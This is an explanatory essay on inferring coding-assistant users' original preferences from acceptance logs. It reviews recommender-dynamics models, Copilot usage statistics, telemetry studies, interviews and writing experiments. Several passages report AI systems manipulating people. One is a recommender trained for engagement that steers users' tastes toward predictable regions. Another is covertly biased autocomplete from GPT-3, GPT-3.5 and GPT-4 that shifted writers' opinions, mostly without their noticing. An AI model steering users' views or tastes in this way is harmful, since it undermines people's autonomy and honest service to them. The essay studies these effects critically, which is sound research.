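A time-stamped log contains much more information than a single table. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) follow one user through a sequence of recommendations and ask whether the user's reactions reveal their original taste.

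They describe the user's taste *p* and each item *q* as lists of numbers, one per attribute, scaled to length 1. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the affinity, which is how much the user likes the item. After the user consumes the item, the new taste is

p + η × affinity × q

scaled back to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. Items the user likes pull the taste towards them, and items the user dislikes push it away.

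Suppose code has two attributes, conciseness and explicitness. Ruth starts with a taste of (0.6, 0.8), and η is 0.5. The assistant shows her a purely concise suggestion, (1, 0). Her affinity for it is 0.6, so her taste moves to (0.9, 0.8), or (0.75, 0.66) after scaling. Measuring her affinity for concise code has therefore lowered her affinity for purely explicit code from 0.8 to 0.66.

An analyst who knows the rule and η can correct for this. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact reactions distinguish the initial taste from all nearby ones if the recommended items span the space of attributes, meaning that they test every direction of taste. A very different initial taste might still have produced the same reactions. Ruth's reaction of 0.6 means her taste for explicitness could be 0.8 or −0.8, and her reaction to the explicit suggestion shows which is right.

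The proof assumes reactions without noise, but noise becomes a serious problem when suggestions are repeated. If the assistant shows Ruth only concise suggestions, her affinity for them reaches 0.993 after six. Another user who started at (0.8, 0.6) would reach 0.998. The two users' reactions differed by 0.2 at first but now differ by less than 0.005, a gap that any realistic noise would hide. The early rows of a log are therefore far more useful than the later ones for reconstructing original tastes. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy reactions to future work.

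Tastes can also converge across a whole population. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study users whose tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends. Many different initial tastes become a few final ones. Under certain conditions, a recommender that wrongly assumes fixed tastes still learns the final ones correctly. A company could have a model that predicts acceptances very well but contains no information about what its users wanted before they signed up.

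Ruth ignored comprehensions in her first weeks but accepted them in month six, and these rules lead to different conclusions about her original preferences. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, if she had mildly disliked comprehensions, each suggestion would have pushed her further away and she would never have accepted them. An analyst using that rule must therefore conclude that she liked them somewhat all along. Under the rule that Lankireddy and colleagues use, she could have started out disliking them.

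Users may also resist the influence of recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know about this influence and consume less in response, which can limit how much their opinions change. If Ruth sometimes dismissed a suggestion to avoid picking up a habit, an analyst who took the dismissal as dislike would misjudge her taste.

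### Learning the rule from past users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to learn from data how tastes change, instead of picking a rule. They want a company to be able to predict, before it releases a new recommender, how that recommender would change its users.

A neural network trained on past interactions takes the lists of items a user has seen and the choices the user made, and produces a probability for each taste the user might have now. A fixed formula, again a logit, converts these into probabilities for the next choice, and training adjusts the network until they match what users chose. To test a new recommender, a program has it pick a list, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the user's history and repeats.

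Another network works backward from a user's later choices to estimate their initial taste. From that estimate, the researchers can simulate how the same person's tastes would have developed with a different recommender from the first day. The estimated initial taste and the simulated tastes are close to Ruth's prior and counterfactual preferences, except that her counterfactual preference involves having no assistant at all.

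The reconstruction depends on the fixed formula because the data record users' choices, not their tastes. Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem looks too hard to solve without some assumption of this kind. They note that even with the formula, different beliefs about a user's taste can lead to exactly the same predicted choices. In their tests, restricting those beliefs to a particular shape was enough to get good answers.

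### Safe shifts

A company that can predict a change in taste still has to judge whether the change is a problem. Carroll and colleagues propose listing a few "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to be a problem, and flagging a recommender that takes users far from them. One candidate is no change from the initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern, who have a similar goal, show that a system can keep a known taste roughly constant by choosing at random from a suitable mixture of items. The other candidate is the "natural" shift, which Carroll and colleagues approximate as the way tastes would develop if recommendations were random.

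To measure the distance, they value the items a user chose under the new recommender using both the taste the user has developed and the safe one. If Ruth now values the comprehensions she accepts at 0.9, and would have valued them at 0.2 with her original taste, each adds 0.7 to the distance. The measure is deliberately cautious and will flag harmless changes, including any in which she simply learned something. It does not determine which changes are acceptable.

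Carroll and colleagues tested all this on simulated users because they could not have known real users' true tastes. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the system to satisfy. Users chose more predictably in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by steering them there, and one trained to maximise long-term engagement did so. The researchers then trained another with a penalty for moving users away from the two safe shifts.

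The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three tastes. The "true" columns use the simulated users' real tastes, and the "estimated" columns use the tastes the network inferred.

| Items judged by | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | With penalty, true | With penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial taste | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
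| Taste under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |

Without the penalty, users were very happy with items that they would not originally have valued at all. The network correctly rated the penalised recommender as safer overall, but it greatly overestimated the score of the unpenalised one, giving 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. The error probably arose because the unpenalised recommender led users into states that were rare in the training data, and a company would most need accurate predictions in those states.

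The simulation also made the method's task easier in some ways. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each. In half of the full dataset, the recommender showed a random selection 80% of the time, so the network had many examples close to the random baseline it had to predict. Even when the researchers tested it with a wrong formula for choices, that formula was almost right, and larger errors in the formula made the results worse. They say they can't guarantee similar results with real people.

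Computing power seems sufficient for this kind of reconstruction. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a related type of network to model how Netflix users' full viewing histories affect their next choice, and its method works for millions of users. But a company with real users can check only whether the model predicted their choices correctly, and a model can do that even if it is wrong about their tastes.

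### Trying the assumptions on code

The three approaches need different things:

| | Data | Assumed about the system | Assumed about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | one table of ratings | recommends by item similarity, with feedback of known strength | all equally likely to follow a recommendation |
| Dean and Morgenstern | every item shown and the exact reaction, in order | shows items that span all the attributes | tastes change by a known rule |
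| Carroll and colleagues | every list shown and the choice made, in order | past recommenders varied enough to learn from | choices follow from tastes by a known formula |

Thousands of people can rate the same film, but most code suggestions appear only once, to one person. To build a table of ratings, an analyst would have to group suggestions into types such as loops and comprehensions. Ruth would then have a single rating for comprehensions, even if she wants them for simple filters and dislikes them for nested conditions. If her work shifted towards simple filters, that rating would rise even though her taste hadn't changed.

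The feedback series also fits coding assistants badly. In the model of Sinha and colleagues, a recommender can only amplify patterns that its users already had. A coding assistant generates suggestions from the surrounding code and from patterns in other people's code, so it can introduce Ruth and her colleagues to something none of them had ever written.

Dean and Morgenstern's method doesn't need a catalogue, since software can turn any piece of code into a list of numbers. But the suggestions have to span the attributes, and an assistant that always offers its best guess may show Ruth hundreds of comprehensions and hardly any loops. The log records a yes or no instead of an exact affinity, and Ruth's answer also depends on whether the code is correct and how long it takes to check. If Ruth comes to trust the assistant, she may also accept more of everything, including suggestions in opposite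 styles. The method can't represent that change because it scales tastes to length 1, so only their direction can change.

The network that Carroll and colleagues use could take the surrounding code as an extra input, so it should be able to predict acceptances even though the context changes with every keystroke. Inferring tastes from those acceptances is harder. Their simulated users always pick something from a list, but Ruth can write her own code instead. The formula would have to include the appeal of that code, which is missing from the log when she accepts a suggestion. If the formula also leaves out trust and habit, a rise in acceptances can only be modeled as a change in taste.

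Simulating an assistant that Ruth has never used would be harder still, because her code and comments shape the suggestions that follow. A realistic simulation would have to produce her code, comments and key presses over thousands of suggestions.

Ruth can write code without suggestions, so a company could observe how people code without them and use that as its baseline. Random recommendations would make little sense here, because random code is nearly always useless.

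Programmers also tend to keep dated copies of their old code. An analyst could estimate Ruth's initial taste from her month-six log alone, then check the estimate against how often she wrote comprehensions in the year before she installed the assistant. This would test a reconstruction against a real person's earlier choices, which none of the three papers did, but it would not test an estimate of her counterfactual preference.

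## What usage logs and interviews from coding assistants show

Carroll and colleagues had to simulate their users, but coding assistants have logged the real choices of millions of programmers. In these logs, acceptance of suggestions rises over months of use. It also varies with factors that have little to do with programmers' preferences, such as how long the software waits before making a suggestion.

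### Six months with Copilot

The largest set of figures is now dated. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) analysed 934,533 users of GitHub Copilot about a year after its general release, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They charted acceptance by time since each user had started, and ITPro's *GitHub*, a news article about the findings, gives the rates. Users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months, 32.1% in the next three and close to 34% in the sixth month.

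Dohmke, who was GitHub's chief executive, and his co-authors thought developers were learning to use the tool and coming to trust it. They saw no sign of the rise slowing after six months. Five percentage points is small compared with Ruth's change from ignoring comprehensions to accepting most of them. But an average over all suggestions can hide many changes like hers if users accept more of one kind of code and less of another.

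The average acceptance rate could also rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose half of all new users accept 38% of suggestions, the other half accept 20%, and all users see the same number of suggestions. The average is then 29%. If seven in ten of the less satisfied users, those who accept 20%, give up within six months, the average among the remaining users is about 34%.

A regression by Dohmke and colleagues helps with this. For a given number of suggestions shown, each additional day of use was associated with about 0.05 more acceptances. The result held when they gave every user a separate constant, which compares each user with themselves over time. In the example above, that comparison would find no rise. It could still mislead if people tend to quit when their own acceptance starts to fall, because the later months would then contain mostly people whose acceptance was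 rising.

Comparing users with themselves also makes it impossible to separate experience from improvements to the model. Suppose a user's acceptances depend on a personal constant *a*, the number of days *t* since they started, and the calendar date *D*, because GitHub keeps improving the model:

acceptances = a + b × t + c × D

Here *b* is the effect of a day's experience and *c* the effect of a day's improvements. For someone who started on date *s*, the date is always *s* + *t*, so

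acceptances = (a + c × s) + (b + c) × t

The personal constant absorbs the first bracket, and the regression estimates *b* + *c*. More data on the same users would not separate *b* from *c*. An analyst could instead compare newcomers and veterans on the same day, when both have the same model, but people who signed up early may differ from people who signed up late.

Improvements to Copilot probably did contribute. Dohmke and colleagues mention them alongside learning when discussing economic forecasts. ITPro reports that users accepted 26% of suggestions at Copilot's launch. If that figure includes people who had used the preview version for months, newcomers later accepted a larger share of suggestions than practised users had at launch, which would point to better suggestions.

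One small comparison holds the model fixed. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports on 21 programmers who labeled their own states of mind, all using the August 2022 version of Copilot. The ten who had used Copilot before accepted 37.6% of suggestions on average, and the eleven first-timers accepted 29.3%. But individuals in each group differed by about 15 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. People who had kept using Copilot may also have liked it from the start.

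### What each explanation would look like in a log

A company with the full records could do much better than a single average:

| Explanation for the rise | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Habit | Users decide faster and accept more faulty suggestions than they used to. Acceptance stays high for a while after the suggestions get worse. |
| Trust | Users decide faster, but accept less after repairing a few bad suggestions. Acceptance rises most for kinds of code that the assistant usually gets right. |
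| Better prompting | Users write more comments and clearer names before a suggestion appears. One fixed model does better on a user's recent code than on the same user's early code. |
| Model updates | Acceptance jumps on the day of an update, for new and experienced users alike. |
| Disappointed users leaving | Those who quit had low or falling acceptance. The rise shrinks among people who stayed for all six months. |

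The effects of model updates and of people leaving are the easiest to check, because the company knows when each happened. To check for better prompting, it could run one model on code from a user's first week and sixth month. But the user's work may have become more routine in the meantime, which would also make it easier to predict.

Trust and habit differ mainly in what happens after an assistant makes bad suggestions. Trust can fall once the user notices the faults, while habit can continue. Ordinary logs contain such episodes only by chance, and if the user misses a run of bad suggestions, misplaced trust will look the same as habit.

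A change in taste should appear in code that users type themselves. If Ruth now writes comprehensions when the assistant shows nothing, habit and trust can't explain it, because there is no suggestion to accept. Logs may contain many such moments, since most calls to the model at JetBrains never led to a visible suggestion. But the software doesn't pick those moments at random. Ruth may also have learned that comprehensions are better without coming to like them more.

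Dohmke and colleagues did not publish these breakdowns, but they did divide developers by their GitHub activity before using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%, a gap about as large as the rise over six months. The less active developers may have gained more from the suggestions, as Dohmke and colleagues argue, but they may also have written more routine code or spotted fewer mistakes.

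### Acceptances come in streaks

Developers' recent behaviour is a good guide to whether they will accept the next suggestion. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* describes a model trained on 2,318 suggestions, 426 of them accepted, from a plugin at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg. Before the assistant generated each suggestion, the model predicted whether the developer would accept it. Its inputs included typing speed, pauses, use of editor commands and file complexity, but no text from the code.

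The researchers used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs, to find which inputs mattered most. The strongest predictor was the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted. Developers who were typing fast without pausing tended to accept suggestions less often, as did those who had been using the editor's help functions and automatic fixes. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model ranked the accepted one higher about 73% of the time.

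The researchers call the role of recent acceptances a "momentum effect", but it may not be state dependence, because they fitted one model to everybody, without a separate constant for each person. The mixed users of population A would appear to have the same momentum, although their earlier choices never affect their later ones. Only nine developers used the plugin regularly, so one or two enthusiasts could have strongly influenced the result.

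The model also measured recent acceptance within a session, and a session spent on repetitive code can produce a streak of acceptances that even the formal test for habit would misclassify as state dependence. Still, the model predicted acceptance fairly well without any information about the suggested code, which matters for anyone who treats an acceptance as evidence of a preference for that code.

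### The same developers with different timing

The same laboratory varied how long the assistant waited before showing a suggestion. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* covers two months of everyday work, apparently by the same nine regular users. The plugin followed three timing rules in turn, each for at least two weeks:

| When the suggestion appeared | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
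|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| After a pause that adapted to the user | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The developers' liking for the model's code is unlikely to have tripled within weeks. Near-instant dismissals by people who were interrupted and didn't read the early suggestions explain very little of the change in the rate. Without those dismissals, the rate under the first rule would have been 267 out of 5,007, or 5.3%.

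Much of the rest may come from how rejections are counted. If an assistant makes a suggestion after every keystroke, a developer who has already decided what to type can add several rejections to the log while finishing one word. If the assistant waits for a pause in typing, the same decision adds one rejection or none. The number of acceptances changed far less than the number of suggestions. The every-keystroke rule was the default and may have run for longer, so the totals aren't comparable week for week.

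Acceptance rates also depend on whether suggestions or lines are counted. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Dasdan, Bakal and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 400 developers at one company accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. The suggestions they accepted must have been shorter on average than those they didn't accept. Shorter suggestions could probably raise the share of suggestions accepted, even if users liked the code no better.

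The timing study was not a randomised experiment. Most of the developers had never used an AI plugin in their editor, so they were gaining experience while the rules changed. Experience alone seems unlikely to have tripled their acceptance rate, but it could explain the step from 15.4% to 18.6%. The researchers calculate that chance would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time, but they treat the 2,257 suggestions as independent, though these came from a handful of people and probably in streaks.

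The adaptive rule also responded to the user, shortening the pause after a minute with many acceptances and lengthening it after a minute with few. The plugin may therefore have caused part of any momentum in that phase.

### What programmers were thinking

Mozannar and colleagues tried to find out what programmers were doing between log entries. Each programmer sorted a coding session of about 12 minutes into twelve kinds of activity. They accepted 34% of suggestions on average, but the rate depended heavily on what they were doing while the suggestion was on screen.

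Programmers accepted suggestions with probability 0.98 when they were "deferring thought". The probability was 0.70 or 0.80 when they were verifying the suggestion, and 0.20 or 0.12 when they were thinking about new code to write, as the paper's text and table give different figures for these two states. With either set of figures, the differences between states are far larger than the rise Dohmke and colleagues found over six months.

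The 0.98 acceptance rate could hardly have been much lower, because the label means accepting a suggestion now and planning to check it later. A fairer comparison uses what the programmers were doing just before the suggestion appeared. Those who had been waiting for a suggestion accepted it 58% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had been writing new code and 17% for those who had been editing their own code.

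Programmers sometimes defer thought, accepting a suggestion before they have evaluated it, so a quick acceptance may not be a sign of habit. Some did this because the editor would then display the code in colour, which made it easier to read. Others wanted to see what Copilot would add next before judging the whole. In about half of these cases, they checked the code immediately after accepting it. When Mozannar and colleagues counted this checking after acceptance, the average verification time rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds.

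Ruth's 0.6 seconds in month six could therefore be the start of a careful inspection. The later edits in her log help a little, since programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before verifying them, against 18% of those they had verified first. Her comprehension was unchanged after five minutes, which makes a deferred inspection less likely but doesn't exclude it.

A quick acceptance can be good evidence of what someone wanted. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use Copilot and distinguished two ways of working. In "acceleration", the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. They glance at a suggestion and accept it if it has the structure and function names they expect. In "exploration", the programmer is unsure how to proceed, so they write an explicit request, compare several suggestions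 and test the result.

A match during acceleration suggests that the programmer had the code in mind before the suggestion appeared, but not that the preference predates the assistant. Ruth may think of a comprehension first because she has spent six months looking at them. During exploration, the programmer may have no preference between two versions of the code until the assistant presents them. For example, someone who has never used a plotting library can't have a favourite way to draw a histogram with it, so the log can't reveal a prior preference.

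### Comments written for the assistant

Programmers also change what they write to get better suggestions. In a scenario that Barke and colleagues modeled on their sessions, a confident Python programmer puts a comment above a function to explain the input format to Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues gave their programmers separate labels for writing documentation and for "prompt crafting", which means writing a comment or code to get a particular suggestion.

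The researchers counted 59 attempts at prompt crafting, and 81% of them ended with an accepted suggestion. But while the programmers were still writing their prompts, they accepted only 11% of suggestions. One programmer wanted to find the location of the largest value in a table of correlations. Copilot offered code that returned the value itself, so the programmer reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion. The log would show a rejection followed by an acceptance, even though the programmer wanted the same thing throughout.

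Some of these comments disappear before anyone else sees the code. For *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues recorded ten computer science students using an Amazon assistant that has since become part of Amazon Q. One student wrote comments such as "get the date from the file name" while working, but the finished program contained only comments explaining how the code worked. An analyst who saw only the final files would miss how the student had learned to ask the assistant for code.

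The students also accepted text they did not need because it resembled what they meant to write. One wanted to type a long instruction to the assistant that began "Write a program that". CodeWhisperer suggested a complete sentence about printing your favourite colour. The student accepted it, deleted more than half, and finished the sentence with the real request. Accepting the suggestion saved a little typing but did not reflect a preference for the suggested program. Checking whether accepted text was kept would probably catch this case, but counting key presses would register it as a success.

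Retained acceptance, the share of suggested text that users keep, is also an unreliable measure of preference. Over three sets of tasks, the share of suggested code lines that remained in the students' final programs rose from 39% to 58% and then to 65%. For suggested comments, it rose from 38% to 58% and then to 88%. The students may have come to trust the assistant, but each set of tasks was also harder than the one before, so they may have needed more help. The recording software had to infer which text came from the assistant, which adds some error. The changes also took place over a few hours of work, which is much too short a time to show a settled change in taste.

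### What developers report about accepting code

People can give reasons for accepting a suggestion that a log wouldn't reveal. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. The study covers chat assistants and coding agents as well as editor suggestions, so an acceptance could involve far more than one line of code.

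Of the respondents, 25.0% read every line of generated code before running it, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. About a third admitted to habits such as accepting code because it "looks right". Respondents who reported these habits more often also reported more bugs in code they had accepted (rank correlation 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match). Both answers came from the same questionnaire, so the link may partly reflect how self-critical respondents are.

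"Looks right" could describe a careless glance or an expert recognising a familiar pattern. More experienced respondents read more carefully. Around one in ten respondents with up to seven years of programming read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. The experts in this sample therefore weren't relying on any greater ability to judge code at a glance.

The interviews revealed motives other than the usual ones of taste, trust and habit. One developer accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and planned to fix any bugs later. A survey respondent approved a change after skimming it because the model's explanation sounded so confident. A log would record both as acceptances, though the first developer neither trusted the code nor particularly wanted it.

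Observation also showed that code can match a developer's preferences even if the developer wrote little of it. Partway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Three developers couldn't find the relevant code. Two others had typed almost nothing but found it immediately, because their teams had given the agent an instruction file that made it follow a familiar structure.

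Such files provide useful evidence that acceptance logs lack. If Ruth's team had written "use comprehensions for simple filters, loops for nested conditions", an analyst would have a direct, dated statement of what the team wanted. The file might reflect months of suggestions, and it wouldn't show whether Ruth agreed with her colleagues. But it would distinguish simple filters from nested conditions, which her acceptances lump together.

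### Where memory and logs disagree

Self-report is weaker on gradual change. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, compared a survey of 62 developers with two years of logs from 800 others, covering more than 151 million events in JetBrains editors. Half of the 800 had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The table shows how much each monthly count tended to change from one month to the next:

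| Activity in the editor | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Debugging sessions | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

In the survey, 82% of developers said AI tools had made them more productive, but half reported no change in how often they edited their code, and 53% reported no change in how often they switched between tasks. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's work in ways they often don't notice. Their conclusion is plausible, but the survey and the logs cover different people, so comparing them can't show that any particular developer was mistaken.

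The logs don't show that the assistant caused the changes either. They begin in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the trends include months before these developers started using the assistant. The researchers also selected only people who used it every month, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such selection can matter. The study followed 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users at a large public-sector organisation. The users were already more active before Copilot arrived, and their recorded activity did not change significantly afterwards, although they felt that it had.

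Neither study reports acceptance rates, so both show more about the work around the suggestions than about why people accepted them. Deletions may have risen because people accepted code and then reconsidered. But people who type more also make more mistakes to delete, and the logs don't link deletions to the suggestions that produced the deleted text.

Asking people about their tastes is harder than asking about their editing. One programmer in Mozannar and colleagues' study worried about whether Copilot "is teaching me to do things the wrong (or old) way". A programmer can suspect this without knowing which preferences it has affected. If Ruth says she has always found comprehensions clearer, we could check that against her old code, but nothing in her files or her log could settle whether she would have switched to them anyway.

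Mozannar and colleagues questioned their programmers within minutes of the task, so the programmers had little time to forget. The researchers also suggest following the same people over time. If Ruth had labeled one session in week one and another in month six, an analyst could see whether she still verified comprehensions before accepting them or had started to defer or skip the check. That would help separate habit from the other explanations. It would not show what she would have come to prefer with a different assistant, because she would have seen the same assistant's suggestions throughout.

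## Experiments that give similar people different suggestions

Ruth can live through her six months only once, with one assistant. Researchers get around this by recruiting many people and randomly assigning the suggestions each one sees. The groups then start out with the same tastes on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the suggestions caused the difference. A group that saw no suggestions gives an estimate of what the others would have wanted without them. Interaction logs don't contain this counterfactual preference, and the experiment estimates it only as an average.

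### From a group average to one person

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

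In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. For every 100 people with that assistant,

answers caused by the suggestions = (45 − 35) + people the suggestions put off

where the last term counts those who would have called social media good if they had written alone. If the suggestions put nobody off, they caused 10 of the 45 favourable answers, or 22%. If they put off five people, they caused 15. The experiment can't reveal how many people they put off, and nothing distinguishes the 10 or 15 from the rest. A company that ran such a test on code could learn that its suggestions had caused at least a fifth of the acceptances of comprehensions, without learning whether Ruth's was one of them.

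The suggestions changed people's posts more than their opinions. Compared with people who wrote alone, those who received suggestions were closer to the assistant's side by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ) in their posts and about 0.2 in their survey answers. Some people probably accepted text that went further than their own views. The effect on the posts was largest among those who finished quickly.

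At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought before they started, and the suggestions had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. The shift is small, but it is another reason not to rely on Ruth's memory of her earlier preference.

### Half a point on a five-point scale

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and four others published two further experiments in the journal *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before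 writing without suggestions.

People who received the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). The same average could result from everyone moving by half a point or from a quarter of them moving by two points.

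The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the information in the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. But people may have skimmed the list, while a suggestion at the cursor is hard to ignore.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before a writing task, which gave a dated record of their prior preferences. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 provided suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who received them moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side. The control group didn't, so the weeks in between can't account for the change.

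About three-quarters of people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the earlier experiment, only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither group's opinions shifted any less. People may not have endorsed the new opinions they kept after learning about the bias, because someone who thinks a biased assistant had no effect on them has no reason to reconsider. To find out which preferences people endorsed, the researchers would have had to show them their own earlier answers and ask them to weigh both sides again.

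The researchers don't know why the opinions moved. One explanation they offer is self-perception, in which people infer what they think from what they have just written. If that is right, accepting a suggestion can help create a preference that a developer assumes the user already had.

### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people with suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet their opinions also ended up closer to the assistant's. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people weren't randomly assigned to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have held different opinions from the start. But in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none started out further from the assistant's position than average, which makes their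 closeness to it at the end more striking.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how a suggestion could affect a writer who doesn't accept it. They sorted the text and suggestions from 1,291 of the 2023 writing sessions into 20 topics. The odds that a writer wrote about a topic were 3.97 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words writers typed themselves.

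Some of this association probably reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the model continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone who has already decided to write about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is safer and points in the same direction. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, although these figures include suggested text that they accepted.

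The researchers also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Two others reacted against the suggestions. One of these two, who had a negative view of social media, found that the favourable suggestions made them want to argue the opposite, and wrote more negative text. Suggestions can therefore move people away from the view they favour, so the unknown term in the formula above may not be zero.

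A log would show each of these two writers rejecting a suggestion and then typing their own text. The suggestion had influenced that text, even though those rows look like the best evidence of an independent preference. The same could be true of Ruth in her first weeks. If she typed a loop after ignoring a comprehension, she may have chosen it partly to resist the assistant, and if she later typed a comprehension by hand, she may have got the idea from a suggestion she had ignored. These experiments were about opinions, and a preference for loops may be easier or harder to shift than a view on fracking.

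### Changes in wording

Suggestions affect how people write as well as what they argue. Before large language models were common in writing tools, Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2018 that suggestions with a positive slant led people to write more positively. In their 2020 paper, *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, they reported that suggestions also made people's writing more predictable. Bhat and colleagues add that people's sentences became shorter.

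Suggestions from more recent models can reflect the habits of a particular culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. They gave suggestions from GPT-4o to a randomly chosen group in each country. The most common suggestions for the food and festival tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas. Indians who received suggestions wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

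These results don't show that the participants' tastes changed. They may have accepted suggestions to save typing, like the person in the paper's opening cartoon, who means to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan but settles for Sylvester Stallone after seeing him suggested. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask participants afterwards which foods or celebrities they preferred.

Indian participants accepted 25% of suggestions in an average task and Americans 19%, even though the suggestions leaned towards American culture. Agarwal and colleagues think the assistant suited Indians worse than Americans, although a developer who judged by acceptance rate would conclude the opposite. One reason they give is that Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. This evidence is weak. The researchers tested the gap on 100 random resamples of the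 same tasks, and with enough resamples almost any gap looks significant. The variation between the resamples suggests that chance could easily have produced a gap of four points.

If suggestions can influence people who don't accept them, researchers need a way to measure influence without relying on acceptances. Welzel and Vincent (2026) did this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* by comparing finished texts. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion in view and one without. The researchers scored every text for its similarity to the suggestion for that task, even if the writer had never seen it. The unaided texts show how much similarity to expect without any influence, since people writing about the same story will use many of the same words anyway.

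| Similarity to the suggestion | Writers who hadn't seen it | Writers who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The difference in meaning was small enough to be due to chance, and the difference in shared words was borderline. Most of the effect came from a task in which the suggestion was a complete answer. When people saw only an outline, their texts moved closer to it in tone but not clearly in anything else. Most people who used a suggestion said it had given them direction, while about a quarter mentioned wording or paraphrasing. The scores count both kinds of influence, including copied phrases.

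Scores like these would be a poor way to judge one person's text. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and we compare a text by someone who saw the suggestion with a text by someone who didn't, the first would share more words with the suggestion only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An analyst could use the method to check whether a thousand programmers, as a group, had drifted towards an assistant's style, but not whether one programmer, such as Ruth, had.

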